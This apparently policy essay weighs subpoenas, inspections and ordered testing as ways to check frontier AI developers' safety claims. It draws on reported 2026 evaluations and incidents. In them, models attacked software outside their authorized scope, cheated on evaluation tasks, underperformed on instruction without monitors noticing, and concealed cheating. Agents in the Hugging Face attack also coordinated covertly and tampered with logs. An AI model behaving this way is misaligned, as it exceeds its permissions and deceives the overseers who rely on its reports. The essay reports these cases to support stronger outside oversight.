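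Anthropic's financial ties to its first named evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, are a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is funding Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

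Evaluators have produced useful work under voluntary terms. METR's list of updates includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, done with Redwood Research, that found new vulnerabilities. But needing the developer's consent also affected their report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first offered two days on site, which grew to six days over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An investigator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

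### Who opposes compulsion, and who opposes particular powers

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, so it doesn't oppose all compulsion, but it also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. I think OpenAI would accept a legal duty to undergo assessment but would resist letting the assessor alone decide what to examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week it described the November programme, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to look cooperative, but also to be careful about what outsiders can read.

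Anthropic's position is clearer because it has lobbied for specific bill text. It would accept compulsory evaluation by registered private bodies, and its main concern in the draft appears to be who can stop a model and how.

Google and Meta have said less about specific powers. Both signed the September accord on outside auditors, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. In 2024 both companies criticised California's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it too, arguing that Congress should set the rules. Trade associations including TechNet and Chamber of Progress lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies and trade associations objected to much more than audits, including legal liability, so their opposition doesn't prove that they would oppose an audit clause on its own.

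SpaceXAI's position is the hardest to classify. Musk publicly supported SB 1047, including its audits, and signed the accord, but his company is asking a court to apply a rule that few disclosure laws would survive. A lawyer for a group opposing the suit told Transformer that one could plausibly say the company wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. This opponent's description fits the company's legal argument better than it fits Musk's public statements.

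## Whether verification means anything without authority to test

Pre-release testing is the power that would cost developers the most, because it can delay a launch and brings outsiders close to their secrets. Congress could avoid that fight by giving an administrator subpoenas and inspections but no right to run a model. A simple argument holds that this compromise would verify nothing important:

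1. The disclosures that matter most concern what a model can do.
2. The developer produces all the records behind those disclosures.
3. Records cannot reveal an ability that nobody tested for, or that somebody tested for badly.
4. An administrator who can't test models can therefore confirm only that the developer's paperwork is consistent.

The first three statements are mostly true, but the conclusion is too strong. Records revealed much in 2026, but outside testers also found things that no subpoena would have uncovered.

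### How much depends on capability

Developers choose safeguards based on their assessment of what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company's framework required safeguards even for internal use. If a developer rates a model too low, its staff can follow every procedure and still apply safeguards that are too weak, and an inspector who checked only the procedures would miss the error.

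But several of the year's worst incidents were also containment failures. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. An inspector could have found that connection without running a model. Claims about isolation and security are process claims, and they can matter as much as test scores.

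### Who holds the records

Before release, the developer usually has almost all the evidence, though outsiders sometimes have some. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, and at least four outside groups tested OpenAI's models in 2026 and kept their own results. But those groups needed OpenAI's agreement. A developer that invites no outside testers has the only set of records, and these are the developers that most need checking.

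Even complete and accurate logs may mislead officials. OpenAI reports that Astra can follow an instruction to do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing. An official who read the log of such a test would see a low score and no sign that the model could have done better.

Records can, however, show that a test was weak. The UK's AISI has found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. If a developer's log shows a low limit, an administrator can call the resulting claim unsupported but not false, because she doesn't know what a better test would have found.

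### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The strongest recent evidence for testing comes from AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra. In earlier incidents, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real software projects outside the exercise, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same. In the tests described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), each scenario placed the model partway through a difficult hacking exercise, after earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, but someone seemed to have left internet access on. There was no real internet access, and other AI models generated the response to each command. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, ran each one five times, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

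Astra tried to insert malicious code into an outside project in 29 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6 percent, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. AISI then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

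These results seem to contradict OpenAI, which had announced on 3 September that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. The two organizations had measured different things:

| | OpenAI's simulation | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI | 100 hacking exercises written to tempt the model |
| What counted | Actions that a user would strongly object to | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
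| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 tasks flagged (0.135%) | 6% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 tasks flagged (0.063%) | 29% of runs |

Both sets of figures can be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem and sees a way out. OpenAI's sentence about authorized scope was too broad, but the same card included AISI's early results as evidence against it. In those results, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. The card gave no figure for Sol, which AISI may not have had yet, so readers couldn't tell that AISI's comparison would favour the older model.

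The rate in the card was 12 percent, less than half of AISI's later figure. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after its early tests, which may explain some of the increase, and the two counts may not cover the same acts. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in normal use, since AISI designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues believe this may have caused some of the attacks.

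An administrator with a subpoena would have found that OpenAI had counted its 34 and 73 flags correctly, and she might have marked the claim as verified. She could not have learned what AISI found from OpenAI's files, because AISI had invented the test. OpenAI had tested for a different form of the same kind of problem by planting an off-limits server for the model to find.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

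METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence than it first appears. METR measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
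|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. The range is wide partly because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks out of 228 that would take a person at least eight hours, so a few disputed runs can change the result substantially.

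METR did not find that OpenAI had misstated anything. All three estimates come from METR's own runs, and METR doesn't compare them with a figure from OpenAI. It considered none of the estimates robust. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly from benchmark scores provided by OpenAI, the company it was checking.

METR's useful discovery was the cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. A published score of "11 hours" would not have shown it. But an official could also find cheating in a developer's raw logs if she knew to look and had the scoring rules. She couldn't rely on asking the model, because AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it.

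### What records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence against the argument is the outside review of July's attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

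The investigators reconstructed the attack in detail. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

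An administrator with good subpoena powers could have learned all this without running a model, and these findings cover far more than whether the paperwork is consistent. In one respect, the records were better evidence than AISI's simulation. The attack reached a real company, which rules out the possibility that the agents would do such a thing only in a simulation.

The investigators still had a limited view, and not only because the first transcripts they received had gaps. OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the review went back only to 26 June. noze adds that 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed, so an investigator can't assume that a log is genuine just because it came from the right server. METR stated that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

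Records alone would not have answered some questions. The Decoder lists what METR wants future investigations to examine, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way, and whether the developer's fixes would work. Answering the first question requires testing the model in those other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

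The records also existed only because the attack had already happened, so an administrator has none to read before a model's first serious failure.

### Would penalties or private testers be enough?

The threat of prison for executives who make false statements probably deters outright lies even if nobody tests the developer's model, but it does much less about claims the developer hasn't tested properly. The state laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only those a developer makes knowingly. A developer that never ran a harder test has no bad result to lie about. Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoided learning the truth as if they had known it, but it is hard to prove that a company chose an easier test to avoid finding a problem.

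Penalties also need a realistic chance of discovery to deter false statements. In the earlier example, a ten-day delay cost a developer about $55 million in sales. If a false statement avoided that delay, and had a one in ten chance of being discovered and fined $1 million, the expected fine would be $100,000. Lost customers and shareholder lawsuits would raise the cost, but they also depend on somebody discovering the truth. Testing makes discovery more likely, so the powers to test and to penalize work better together.

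Private testers may be able to test models as well as officials can. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's tests of Astra against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved a lot on easy, medium and hard problems but solved none in the most difficult group. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra for deception and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Although this result favored OpenAI, Apollo warned that Astra often showed signs of knowing it was in a test, and that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

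Private testers have no right of access to the models they evaluate. METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about Sol that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology finds a related gap in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose yearly audits would not check whether a developer's report was complete or its redactions justified.

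Congress could solve this by authorizing an administrator to appoint a private testing team, decide what access the team gets, and publish its findings. Officials wouldn't have to do the testing themselves. Private testers may well be enough if someone with legal authority sends them, but they can't replace that authority if they need the developer's invitation.

### When a test gives false assurance

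Tests can also miss how serious a flaw is if they end too early. CAISI's experts first thought that the two flaws they found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and OpenAI says that only further analysis changed their minds.

A weak official test could be worse than none if people take it for a strong one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A good test would detect the ability 80 percent of the time, a poor one 20 percent of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance that the model is dangerous is:

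- after the good test, (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5 percent;
- after the poor test, (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8), or about 17 percent.

The agency has learned almost nothing from the poor test, but the headline could be "government testers found no danger" after either test. A developer could quote it to nervous customers, much as Madoff could point to examinations that had found nothing.

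Even experienced testers make mistakes that affect their results. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. But AISI had misconfigured a router, which gave both models more initial access than it intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits, such as the lack of a human security team defending the network. These errors and simplifications probably made the models look more capable of attacking a real company than they are, but a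 different mistake could have made a dangerous model look safe.

A badly designed test can also hurt people. In an earlier AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents that AISI had given live internet access acted against real people and organizations. According to OpenAI, AISI hadn't told the agents explicitly what they could use that access for, which AISI considers a possible cause.

AISI disclosed both the router error and the incident, and an agency that discloses such problems is much less likely to mislead anyone. An agency could also measure how good its testers are. In an "auditing game", one team trains a model to hide an ability and another tries to find it. AISI has used such a game to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If an agency's testers find the hidden ability in only two of ten models, the public should know that before it reads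 their next report of finding no problems.

The risk of false assurance is a good reason to fund testers properly and to publish a test's limits beside its result. It does not justify relying on the developer's tests alone, since those can fail in the same ways and the developer has less reason to admit a failure.

### Ordering a test and watching it run

Congress could let an administrator order a developer to run a named test on its own machines and send someone to watch. This would be a middle option between document powers and a full testing agency. Other US regulators have similar powers. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a chemical manufacturer to test a substance and report the results. Under federal air-pollution rules, many factories must give officials 30 days' notice of a required emissions test so that an observer can attend.

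For the invented model, the order might work like this:

1. The administrator names the Pathogen Laboratory Test and asks for five runs, with the refusal training removed and a search tool switched on.
2. An observer arrives the next morning. She checks that the hash of the model's weights matches the version the developer plans to release.
3. The developer's engineers run the test while she watches. They may not discard a run.
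4. She leaves with a copy of every answer, and her office scores them.

If the five scores fall between 61 and 65 percent, the developer has to explain why it published 41 percent. Two or three technical officials could run this check in a few days without renting computers or holding the model's weights. The officials would choose the test as well as watch it, unlike in the NRC's new security drills.

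The developer's engineers would still run the tests, and they have no reason to bring out the model's full abilities. The administrator could reduce this problem by requiring them to use the same settings that produced the scores the developer advertises. A company that gives its model ten attempts and a full set of tools on a coding benchmark would find it hard to justify one attempt and no tools on a biology test.

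Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The developer would see the questions, so the administrator couldn't keep them secret for next time. An observer also can't tell whether the model has recognized the test. And the administrator has to know what to ask for. Help Net Security reported that AISI concluded from its Astra work that past incidents help testers design good tests, but that spotting new kinds of failure remains an open problem. An observer with a fixed order can't follow up a strange answer, as testers with their own access can.

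An agency as small as CAISI could start with these orders and reserve its own testers for the models it is most worried about. The statute would have to authorize the orders explicitly.

### What each kind of claim needs

Without authority to test, an administrator can catch a developer that lies, leaves things out or claims more than its evidence supports. She can't discover what the developer itself doesn't know. How much that matters depends on the claim:

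| Claim | With records, interviews and inspection only | What a power to test would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Process claim**: "We completed the safety review" | She can usually settle it | Little, except for checking that a promised safeguard works |
| **Result claim**: "The model scored 41 percent" | She can usually settle it if the logs are complete and genuine | A repeat of the test; watching it run is normally enough |
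| **Capability claim**: "The model cannot help a novice" | She can show that it is unsupported, or false if the developer already has contrary evidence | The only way to find an ability that the developer missed; testers need their own access |
| **Completeness claim**: "No reportable incident occurred" | She can find hidden incidents but never prove that there are none | Hints about where to look, and what an agent might have done in other circumstances |

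The argument therefore holds for capability claims but largely fails for the rest. An administrator who has no power to test can still be useful if her findings make the limits of the evidence clear. For the sentence about novices, she could write that the developer's records, though limited, support it, and that nobody independent has tried to disprove it.
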